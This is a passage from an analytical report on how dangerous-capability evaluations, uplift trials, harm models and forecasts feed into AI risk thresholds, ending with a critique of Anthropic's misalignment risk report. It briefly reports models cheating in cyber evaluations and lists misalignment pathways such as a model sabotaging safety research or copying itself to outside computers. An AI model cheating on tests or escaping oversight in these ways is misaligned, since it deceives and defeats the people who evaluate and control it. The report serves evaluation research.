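A rule that requires only one success can still be sensible. A model is very unlikely to complete 32 steps of an attack by accident, so one genuine success shows that it has the ability. Real attackers can also often try again after a failure. The bigger danger is that the success isn't genuine. AISI reported in July 2026 that it found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Reading the record of the successful run would guard against this better than calculating a confidence interval.

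To detect models that succeed fairly often, evaluators could require the lower end to be above a chosen rate, such as 5%. The table shows how often a model would trigger each rule.

| Rule | True rate 1% | True rate 5% | True rate 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 success in 10 runs | 10% | 40% | 89% |
| Lower end above 5%, 10 runs (at least 3 successes) | 0.01% | 1% | 32% |
| Lower end above 5%, 50 runs (at least 7 successes) | Almost never | 1% | 90% |

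With only ten runs, the stricter rule would miss about two-thirds of models with a true rate of 20%. GPT-5.5 would trigger it on AISI's count but not on OpenAI's. Fifty runs would largely solve the problem but cost five times as much.

Anterola and colleagues prefer zero because a company could dispute any other figure. But their rule still implies a figure, because the number of runs determines how low a success rate it is likely to detect. A model has an even chance of triggering the rule at a true success rate of 6.7% with ten runs, or 0.7% with 100. Fixing the number of runs in advance prevents a company from choosing it to suit the result, but someone still has to decide how low a success rate is worth detecting.

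### How much computing the model may use

A model's score also depends on its token budget, the amount of text it may read and write during an attempt. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on seven benchmarks with budgets ten to 1,000 times the usual size. Larger budgets substantially improved scores in several fields, including cybersecurity and mathematics.

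Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. A test with a small fixed budget could therefore most underestimate the newest models, which companies are deciding whether to release. Letting models submit more than one answer also raised scores on every benchmark where the researchers studied it. On some, telling the model whether each answer was right helped considerably.

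In AISI's simulated attack, models get up to 100 million tokens per run. Anterola and colleagues cite gains of up to 59% when the budget rises from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off, and AISI expects performance to keep improving beyond that. A result of zero out of ten therefore applies only to the budget tested, and a wealthy attacker might have a larger one.

AISI uses a much smaller budget, 2.5 million tokens, for the shorter tasks in its human baseline. This limit makes models from different years comparable. Without it, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate the task length they can handle. But the limit also understates what a model can do, which makes the results less suitable for deciding whether the model is safe.

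McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve that shows success at each budget. The high-budget end applies to well-funded attackers and the low-budget end to people with little money. A company could still derive a level from the curve, but it would have to state which budget the level assumes.

### Ruling a danger in and ruling it out

Evaluators can ask whether they have shown that a model is dangerous or whether they have shown that it isn't, and the same results can get opposite labels depending on which question they ask. For example, if a model fails all ten runs, they haven't shown that it has the ability, but they haven't ruled it out either.

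Anterola and colleagues report that in 2025 OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High for biology as a precaution, though the company said it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model met that threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic had similarly decided, provisionally, that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI presented its biology tests for GPT-5.5 as a way to rule out the Critical level.

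Suppose evaluators begin with a 50% chance that a model can complete an attack one time in five, and a 50% chance that it can't do so at all. After ten failures, the chance that it has the ability is

0.5 × 0.107 / (0.5 × 0.107 + 0.5) = 9.7%.

If safeguards are worthwhile above a probability of 5%, as in the earlier moderation example, the company should still apply them. After 20 failures, the probability falls to 1.1% and the safeguards are no longer worthwhile. The 50% starting point is only a guess, but the example shows why a company can reasonably restrict a model that has failed every test.

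A precautionary classification leads to the right safeguards in such a case, but it makes the label less informative. "High" could mean that a model almost certainly has an ability, or that there is a 10% chance it does. A company could avoid this confusion by publishing the probability beside the level.

### A trial with 153 novices

An uplift trial measures a model's effect on people more directly than a test of the model alone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks attempting five biology tasks. The tasks represented stages in making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus in the trial was a harmless one that laboratories use to carry genes. The researchers randomly gave 77 people access to AI models and the internet, and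 gave the other 76 access to the internet only.

The main measure was whether someone completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so. The success rate with AI was therefore 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial can't rule out that AI more than doubled novices' success rate, or that it cut the rate by three-quarters.

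The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Other measures suggest that AI did help a little:

- In growing cells, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it. A one-sided test gave a p-value of 0.059, just short of the usual standard for significance.
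- People with AI completed that task about six days sooner.
- When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, more people with AI reached 21 of them.

Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the difference in growing cells was significant (79.7% versus 62.5%). But this comparison is less trustworthy than the full one, because the people who kept attending might have differed between the groups.

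To use more of the data, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in one statistical model after the trial. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The probability of any benefit was about 86%. If the uncertainty is roughly lognormal, the chance that AI more than doubles the likelihood of success is about one in eight.

The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't make novices several times more successful at tasks like these, but it can't rule out smaller effects, including a doubling. The companies' thresholds use the words "meaningful" and "significantly", which don't specify whether a 1.4-fold increase would count.

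The researchers also warn against treating their estimate as the worst case. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access to it never uploaded a picture. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, and their users may be more skilled. On the other hand, the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which made success easier than it would be in the real world. It's hard to say how AI would affect those stages.

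### When models outgrow the tests

If a model passes nearly every task, the tests can't show how much further its abilities go. Evaluators then have to look for other evidence, as Anthropic did for its AI research threshold. A doubling in the pace of AI progress can meet that threshold.

In February 2026, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its own staff to conclude that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the company's evidence inadequate. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR was persuaded mainly by later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

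In its next report, in August, Anthropic again rated the risk low and concluded that the threshold had not been met. The company was less sure this time because models had saturated its best task-based tests (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026), but the rating did not show this.

Outside evaluators had the same difficulty. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. It also ran a few of its own tests during ten working days of access.

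The public August report said that AI had sped up research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and it described a speed-up above two as plausible, although Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. Both "less than two" and "about two" describe that figure correctly, but "less than two" suggests that the threshold is safely out of reach.

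In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. These findings are consistent because the threshold is an early warning, and crossing it doesn't make a catastrophe likely. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not been crossed, which a probability would have conveyed better than a yes or no.

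METR also estimated the pace of progress from an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Adding Anthropic's recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

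The threshold also requires AI to be a plausible cause. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) read METR's evidence as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but was not involved in the assessment and was giving a personal opinion.

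Outsiders can't easily resolve the disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Even people who saw that evidence were uncertain how to interpret it.

Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the filing, the company said it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card is about one existing model, while the filing is based on the company's overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models.

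Anthropic's policy allows it to act on such expectations, which matters because the company admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. But Anthropic doesn't say in the filing how much acceleration it expects, from which models or by when. If it had predicted, for example, a 70% chance that progress in 2027 would be at least twice as fast as the baseline, people could later check whether that happened.

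## Can a capability score be turned into expected harm?

Suppose a new model completes six of ten simulated cyberattacks, and its developer wants to know how much damage a public release would do. Besides the score, the developer needs to know who would use the model for attacks, how often, and how much damage they would do, as well as how much harder real networks are to break into than the simulated one.

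Murray and colleagues, at SaferAI, have proposed a method for estimating these quantities. It treats the harm from one kind of attack as a product:

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

The harm due to AI is this product when attackers have AI, minus the same product when they don't. Here is an invented example:

| | Without AI | With AI |
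|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 130 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 12 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 8% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.2 million |
| Expected damage per year | $50 million | $150 million |

AI adds about $100 million a year. No single factor rises by more than 60%, but together they triple the damage.

### The six steps

1. **Choose scenarios.** Analysts can't model every possible attack, so they pick representative combinations of attacker, target and method.
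2. **Build a model of each scenario.** They break it into the factors above and divide the attack into steps.
3. **Estimate the baseline.** They use past incidents and expert advice to estimate each factor in a world where attackers get no real help from AI.
4. **Choose indicators.** For each factor, they look for a test whose score says something about how much AI would change it.
5. **Estimate the uplift.** Experts say what each factor would become if attackers had a model with a given score.
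6. **Combine the estimates.** A computer simulation turns the ranges for each factor into a range for the total.

Step 5 converts the score into an estimate of harm. No data link benchmark scores to crime, so the method relies on expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting experts' estimates. For example, an expert might estimate how likely a ransomware gang would be to break into a small company's network using a model that can solve a particular hacking puzzle.

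The result could be a statement such as "a 10% chance of more than $1 billion in damage per year", which a regulator could compare with a risk threshold. Murray and colleagues intend the method for dangers with an identifiable chain of events, such as cyberattacks. They don't claim it works for diffuse dangers, such as disruption of the job market.

### Nine kinds of cyberattack

The most thorough application so far is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). It models nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The others include ransomware attacks on small and large companies and sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites.

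The model divides each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 goals that attackers pursue, such as getting into a network or spreading through it. An attack succeeds only if every step does, so the model multiplies together each step's probability of success, given that the previous step succeeded. A Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which quantities depend on which, links the benchmark scores to the steps and the other factors.

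The researchers considered two dozen benchmarks and used two. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. Neither tests whether a model can deceive people, yet phishing, which depends on deception, had the largest estimated uplift from the AI of late 2025. That estimate must therefore come mostly from general beliefs about AI and hardly at all from the benchmark scores.

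The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They estimated only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. A full set of answers was 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five difficulty levels. For each estimate, an expert gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. The experts then discussed their answers and estimated again.

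To combine the answers, the simulation picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times, so the final distribution reflects both each expert's uncertainty and the disagreement among experts.

The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. One expert gave a figure a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same answer for every task linked to a factor, as if the score made no difference. Experts far from the group's view have a reason to give wider ranges, but some did so much more consistently than others. The correlation between distance from the group and width of range varied from 0.08 to 0.8.

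### Language models as experts

Collecting human estimates for all nine scenarios would have taken too long, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated the other eight while playing five different cybersecurity experts. The researchers also had it estimate the ransomware scenario to compare its estimates with the humans'. Its probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average, but its quantities were as much as 70% lower. These gaps multiply, and the humans' estimate of the increase in total harm was in some cases more than ten times the model's.

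The language model also sometimes predicted less harm from an AI that could solve a harder task. That makes no sense, because the researchers had told it that such an AI could solve all the easier tasks too.

The AI of late 2025 increased expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. One possible reason for the reductions, given by the language model, is that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. The language model often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which lowers the mean even if the best guess goes up.

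For example, suppose the baseline estimate of damage has a best guess of $1 million and a range from $0.2 million to $20 million. The study uses a distribution for quantities whose mean is (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest)/6, which is about $4 million here. If the estimate with AI has a best guess of $1.2 million and a range from $0.5 million to $3 million, the mean is about $1.4 million. AI seems to cut the damage by two-thirds, even though the best guess has risen by a fifth.

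No single factor explains the results. The researchers divided each increase among the factors by comparing the logarithms of their growth. In the invented example above, the chance of success would account for 43% of the increase. The most important factor varied by scenario, though it was never the number of attempts per attacker. All four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so estimating any one of them precisely would leave the total almost as uncertain as before.

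The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but think the results can help set priorities. Even that requires care, because a language model supplied the uplift estimates for eight of the nine scenarios. The scenario models also assume that defenders don't adapt and that attackers can use AI without safeguards.

### A price for each kind of release

Anterola and colleagues estimated how much harm a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add in a year under different kinds of access. Safeguards and access are central to their calculation.

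They start from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. This estimate includes spending on defence and leaves out stolen intellectual property. Victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, but many victims never report.

Anterola and colleagues divided the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack. For each kind, they assumed a percentage of extra attempts due to AI and a success rate for those attempts. Four of the ten are shown here:

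| Kind of attack | Attempts per year without AI | Extra attempts | Success rate of extra attempts | Damage per success | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password phishing and account takeover | 80 million | 20% | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 2 million | 15% | 20% | $250,000 | $15 billion |
| Ransomware against large organisations | 50,000 | 10% | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
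| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 60 | 2% | 0.2% | $3 billion | $7 million |

With public access, the ten kinds add up to $67.9 billion a year. Commodity crime, such as phishing, email fraud and ransomware against small firms, accounts for $49.65 billion of this. Skilled groups that attack large organisations account for $18 billion, and the most sophisticated attackers for about $0.25 billion.

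The capability score affects only the success rate for the two kinds of attack by skilled groups. Mythos Preview completed six of its ten runs of the simulated network attack described earlier, so the calculation uses a rate of 60%. With two completed runs, the total would be $55.9 billion, and with none it would be $49.9 billion. Nearly three-quarters of the estimated harm therefore doesn't depend on the score. A large figure isn't absurd for a model that is bad at breaking into networks, since it could still write good phishing emails, but the figure comes from the assumed percentages rather than the test.

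The paper also calculates the success rate by multiplying probabilities for each step of the attack, most of them from the ransomware scenario in the nine-scenario study. This gives 8.4% instead of 60%, a sevenfold gap that the paper calls an open question. Using the lower figure would reduce the total to about $52 billion.

The calculation may also leave out a large effect, because it counts only the extra attempts and ignores any help AI gives to criminals who would have attacked anyway. The assumed success rate for ransomware attacks on large organisations is 50% without AI. If AI raised that rate to 60% for all attempts, including those that would have happened anyway, this kind of attack would add $32 billion a year in expected harm instead of $12 billion.

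### What access would be safe enough?

Anterola and colleagues then multiplied the harm by a factor for each kind of access, with public access set at 1. The table shows the results for their central estimate of existing cybercrime and for the two ends of its interval.

| Access | Added harm if cybercrime costs $100 billion | $500 billion | $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the model | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
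| Public access through the company | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Trusted customers only | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| The company's own staff only | Below $0.01 billion | Below $0.01 billion | Below $0.01 billion |

Their reference point was $1 billion, the amount of property damage that counts as catastrophic under a California law on frontier AI. To bring expected harm below that, safeguards would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% (1/67.9) of what it would be with public access. The required level ranges from about 0.7% to 7% across the interval for the cost of cybercrime.

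The paper calls all of this illustrative. One reason is that its figures for the ten kinds of attack were chosen to total $500 billion, so raising one requires lowering another. The large share for commodity crime is therefore an assumption rather than a finding.

The access multipliers also have no source. For trusted customers, they run from 0.001 for the least skilled attackers to 0.09 for the most skilled. The result that harm under trusted access stays below $1 billion follows almost directly from assuming that trusted access blocks more than 99% of the harm.

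Finally, the $67.9 billion total excludes any benefits of AI for defenders. If defensive AI prevented half of the added commodity crime, the total would fall to $43.1 billion, and if it prevented all of it, to $18.25 billion. Defensive AI could also prevent crimes that would have happened anyway. If it cut existing cybercrime by 14%, the savings would exceed $67.9 billion.

The only strong claim Anterola and colleagues make is that public access adds more than $1 billion a year in harm. If we ignore the benefits to defenders, this claim is fairly safe, because the central estimate would have to be 68 times too high to make it false. However, $1 billion is only 0.2% of what cybercrime already costs, so almost any popular tool that gave criminals a little help would exceed it. The California figure also applies to a single incident, whereas most of the $67.9 billion comes from millions of small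 crimes. A different reference point could reverse the verdict even if the harm estimate stayed the same.

The comparison is also with a world without AI, but a company deciding whether to release another model would want to know how much harm that model adds when criminals already have others.

The paper doesn't use the dollar figures to set its one-success threshold for stronger safeguards. Like Koessler and colleagues, it favors using such calculations to inform thresholds, not to decide whether a company releases a model.

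### Why biology is harder

Anterola and colleagues tried the same approach for biological weapons and decided not to give a figure. Cybercrime leaves records of how many attacks occur, how often they succeed and what they cost, so people can correct a bad estimate. Sophisticated biological attacks are too rare for anyone to observe these quantities. Experts can still give estimates, but no one can check whether they are right.

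The available tests are another obstacle, because the authors found none that covers the whole process, leaves room for better models to score higher, and has been confirmed by more than one organisation. The wording of the companies' thresholds is less of a problem, because their lower biological thresholds all describe roughly the same thing.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) gives totals for one narrow danger, an epidemic started deliberately by an individual or a very small group. The estimates compare today's risk with the risk if AI enabled a further 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helped attackers with planning. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. The table shows medians, with 90% ranges in brackets.

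| | Chance of such an epidemic per year | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti, baseline | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 2,000 (146–35,000) |
| Righetti, with AI help | 1.0% (0.15–13%) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Reviewers, baseline | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 2,000 (100–68,000) |
| Reviewers, with AI help | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

The two sets of medians are close, but the reviewers were commenting on Righetti's report, so its figures may have influenced theirs. The ranges are more informative. In the scenario with AI help, the top of Righetti's range for deaths is about 250 times the bottom.

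If Righetti's uncertainty is roughly lognormal, the expected harm with AI help is about 58,000 deaths a year, four times the median.

Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths at about $100 billion and suggests that this would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But that definition describes damage that actually happens, while the $100 billion is an average over many years with no epidemic and a rare year with perhaps millions of deaths.

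### Asking forecasters directly

Another approach is to ask people to estimate the overall risk directly instead of modelling it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, first without any assumptions and then assuming that AI had reached certain abilities.

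| Assumption | Median expert's estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with protections against jailbreaks and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

The last two rows are encouraging because the safeguards remove nearly nine-tenths of the increase in risk. The middle two are odd because the estimate is slightly higher for a model that did well on a test than for one that enabled half of non-experts to make a virus, which would surely be more alarming. The difference may be noise, but the experts still seem to have treated a test score as almost equivalent to the real ability.

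Most participants expected AI to reach that test score after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025. If the conditional estimate is right, the risk for 2028 is now about 1.5%.

A later survey found no such increase. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the views of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Their median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%. We can't treat the two surveys as a trend, because the respondents and the question were different. The later question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. But if passing the test had convinced most specialists that the risk was five times higher, we would expect some increase in the median.

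The forecasts also varied widely around the median. A quarter of the forecasters put the chance at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high. For an outbreak that did $1 trillion in damage, the expected loss would be $50 million at the lower figure and $10 billion at the higher one. A $1 billion precaution that prevented the outbreak would therefore be worth its cost at the higher figure but not at the lower one.

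The forecasters in the survey also predicted the results of the trial described earlier, in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks. The median forecaster expected 12% of novices without AI and 27% of those with it to complete the three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%, while virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%.

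Participants in the 2025 survey expected AI to take longer than it did to do well on a virology test, and participants in the later survey expected it to help novices in a laboratory more than it did. This is a reason for caution when converting scores into expected harm, because a model can do much better on a test than expected and still be less useful than expected.

After seeing the results, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked for estimates in case a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, and the median rose to 0.7%. The forecasters therefore expected a fivefold increase in novices' laboratory success to only about double the risk of a large outbreak, compared with the original 0.3%.

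### Are the numbers worth having?

Defenders of quantitative models argue that even poor estimates show what to measure. Anterola and colleagues' work supports this. Their result depends heavily on how well a company keeps criminals away from its model, and they list what an auditor would need to measure, such as how often people with false identities pass the checks and how often jailbreaks work. Those measurements would be useful even if every dollar figure in the paper were wrong.

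The history of nuclear power also offers some support. Critics attacked the probabilities in the 1970s American reactor safety study mentioned earlier. But the study had identified small leaks and operator errors as major sources of risk, and a combination of the two led to the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

Critics worry, as did the intelligence officials who avoided percentages, that exact figures make guesses look scientific. A figure of $67.9 billion looks precise to the nearest $100 million, but the baseline used to calculate it is uncertain by a factor of ten. Readers may remember the figure without its caveats.

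A fixed formula can also leave out the most important factors. If AI made ransomware much more profitable, more criminals would take it up. If losses rose sharply, companies would spend more on security and governments might intervene. An expert can account for these responses when estimating next year's total damage, but not when estimating a single step of a single attack.

Supporters of the step-by-step approach reply that narrow questions are easier to answer, and that experts who give only a total may be imagining quite different attacks. These are good reasons to ask about the steps, but they don't justify trusting the total calculated from them. If experts agree on every step and still disagree about the total, they probably disagree with the formula. Researchers could ask the same experts to estimate both the steps and the total, and a large gap between the experts' total and the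 calculated one would show that the formula was missing something.

Neither approach has much of a track record on AI, and the totals will be hard to check. An extra $67.9 billion would raise the cost of cybercrime by 14%, but estimates of that cost range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so nobody could detect the increase. Predictions about one kind of attack would be easier to test. Insurers, for instance, know the number and size of the ransomware claims they pay each year, so a model that predicted a doubling of successful attacks on insured companies could be proved wrong within a year or two.

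## How do errors compound when judgements are combined and cut at a threshold?

Most verdicts about an AI model's safety combine several judgements. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "low". Misalignment roughly means that a model acts in ways a reasonable, fully informed person would object to. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases the rating on eight main claims, most of which contain words such as "unlikely" or "low". How far readers should trust such a rating depends partly on the aggregation rule, which is the method for combining the judgements.

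### Taking the highest level

A common rule is to rate overall risk at the level of the worst individual risk. Suppose a company calls a yearly risk of catastrophe very low if it is below 1%, low from 1% to 5%, and medium from 5% to 20%. Its model poses eight independent risks, each just under 1%. Each is rated very low, so the overall rating is very low. But the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is about 1 − 0.99⁸, or nearly 8%, which is medium.

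The rule can fail even if the risks are not independent. If no two of the eight could happen in the same year, the total risk would be just under 8%. It would stay just under 1% only if all eight always happened together.

The error is limited, because the total can't be more than the largest risk multiplied by the number of risks. It is small when one risk is much larger than the others combined. For example, if one risk is 4% and seven others are 0.01% each, the total is 4.07%, and the highest level describes it well. The error is largest for a long list of similar risks.

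### Splitting one hazard into several

Taking the highest level also lets an analyst lower the overall rating by dividing a danger into smaller parts. A danger with a 6% chance is medium on the scale above. If an analyst divides it into eight separate routes, each with a 0.75% chance, every route is very low. The overall rating drops by two levels, although the model is as dangerous as before.

Splitting can have the opposite effect under other rules. If the company adds up one point for each very low risk and three for each medium one, the same split raises the score from 3 to 8.

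Anthropic's report lists eight pathways from misalignment to catastrophe, such as a model sabotaging safety research or copying itself to outside computers. Another company might describe the same danger in three broad pathways. If each company used the highest level among its pathways as its overall rating, the company that analysed the danger in more detail would tend to get the lower rating, even if neither company intended this.

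Adding the probabilities before assigning a level solves the problem, since 8 × 0.75% is 6% again. A company can also divide its limit among the routes. If it will accept a total risk of 1%, each of the eight routes has a limit of 0.125%, which a route at 0.75% exceeds. Splitting the same danger into 16 routes would not bring any of them within the limit, because the limit for each route would halve along with its probability.

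### Averaging and multiplying levels

An average of levels depends on the numbers someone chose for them, as the first section showed. It also falls when testers find more minor dangers. Take a model with one high finding, coded as 3, and one medium finding, coded as 2, for an average of 2.5. If testers then discover three low findings, each coded as 1, the average drops to 1.6, and the model's rating improves even though testers have found more danger.

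Multiplying probabilities expressed in words is even less reliable. For example, a catastrophe might require a model to attempt something harmful, get past the safeguards and do lasting damage, and an assessor might call the chance of each step low. If "low" means 5%, the product is 0.0125%, or 1 in 8,000. If it means 20%, the product is 0.8%, or 1 in 125. A fourfold difference in the meaning of "low" therefore becomes a 64-fold difference in the product. A fourfold disagreement is realistic, since intelligence analysts have disagreed by that much about the phrase "serious possibility".

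The gap remains when the assessor adds several such products. Ten separate dangers of this kind would have a total risk of about 0.1% on the first reading and 8% on the second.

### Estimates compound too

Numbers remove the ambiguity, but they can still be wrong, and their errors also multiply. Suppose an estimate of expected harm is the product of six factors, and the true value of each has a 90% chance of being between a third of the best guess and three times the best guess.

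If the errors are independent, some factors will be too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel. On a logarithmic scale, the typical error grows with the square root of the number of factors, so the product of six factors that are each uncertain threefold is uncertain by a factor of 3^√6, or about 15. If the errors are perfectly correlated, none of them cancel, and the uncertainty is a factor of 3⁶, or 729.

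Most real estimates are somewhere between these extremes, and even a weak correlation makes a large difference:

| Correlation between each pair of errors | Uncertainty of the product |
|---|---|
| 0 | Factor of 15 |
| 0.1 | Factor of 27 |
| 0.3 | Factor of 70 |
| 0.5 | Factor of 154 |
| 1 | Factor of 729 |

Errors can be correlated when the same person estimates every factor. Someone who overrates AI's usefulness to criminals will probably expect too many attackers, too many attempts and too high a success rate. The simulation by Murray and colleagues partly accounts for this, because each run samples all the factors from the same expert's estimates.

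Some assessors try to be careful by taking the top of every range. With six factors, this gives a result 729 times the central estimate. If the errors are independent and roughly lognormal, the chance that the true harm is that high is only about 1 in 36,000. Multiplying the six best guesses gives too low a figure. The expected harm is nearly four times that product, because tripling the harm adds more than cutting it to a third removes. Simulating the whole range avoids both mistakes.

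Adding estimates usually produces less relative error than multiplying them. If eight independent risks are about the same size and each is uncertain by a factor of 3, their total is uncertain by a factor of only about 1.5. But the errors don't cancel if all eight estimates depend on the same doubtful assumption.

### Anthropic's sum

Anthropic's report defines misalignment risk as the expected catastrophic harm that remains after the company's efforts to prevent it. Mowshowitz, in a commentary called *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through the argument claim by claim. The report divides the risk from misalignment that arises by accident into three kinds:

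- known misalignment, which the company has reason to think exists;
- unknown pervasive misalignment, which would affect a model's behaviour in a wide range of situations;
- unknown context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only in conditions narrow enough for testing to miss.

For each kind, the risk is

probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that goes unmitigated.

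The total also includes dangers outside the eight pathways and misalignment that someone creates on purpose.

This is a calculation of expected harm, and its structure is sound. Mowshowitz calls it an accounting identity, which means that it is true by definition but helps only if someone can measure the parts. Anthropic describes them in words:

| Part of the sum | Probability and harm | Is the harm likely to be mitigated? |
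|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is "low" | "Likely" |
| Unknown and pervasive | "Very unlikely" to exist | "Somewhat likely" |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Expected harm is "low" | "Likely" |
| Outside the eight pathways | Threat modelling is "sufficient" | No separate claim |
| Created on purpose | Risk is "low" | No separate claim |

None of the eight claims gives a severity level for pervasive misalignment. Expected harm is probability multiplied by severity, so it can't be calculated without that level. Even a very small probability doesn't guarantee low expected harm if the harm could be enormous.

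The words for the other two factors are also imprecise. On the scale that US intelligence agencies use, "very unlikely" means 5–20%. If the probability is 5% and mitigation works 60% of the time, the chance of an unmitigated catastrophe is 2%. If "very unlikely" instead means 1 in 1,000, the chance is 0.04%, fifty times lower. Anthropic may well have meant something closer to 1 in 1,000. But Mowshowitz complains that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions, which makes the conclusion partly a matter of impression.

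He also disputes the claim that harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is somewhat likely to be mitigated. If such misalignment existed, the company would have failed to notice it, so it would probably fail to limit the damage too. The factors are therefore dependent, and the last one has to describe how well mitigation works when misalignment has already escaped detection. If mitigation works 60% of the time in general but only 10% in that situation, the unmitigated share is 90% instead of 40%, and the risk more than doubles.

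### Four arguments that could fail together

Anthropic supports its judgement that unknown pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" with four weaker claims. Its experience with earlier models and its alignment tests each lead it to judge such misalignment "unlikely". Its experiments with deliberately misaligned models and its knowledge of how it trained its current models each lead it to judge it "somewhat unlikely".

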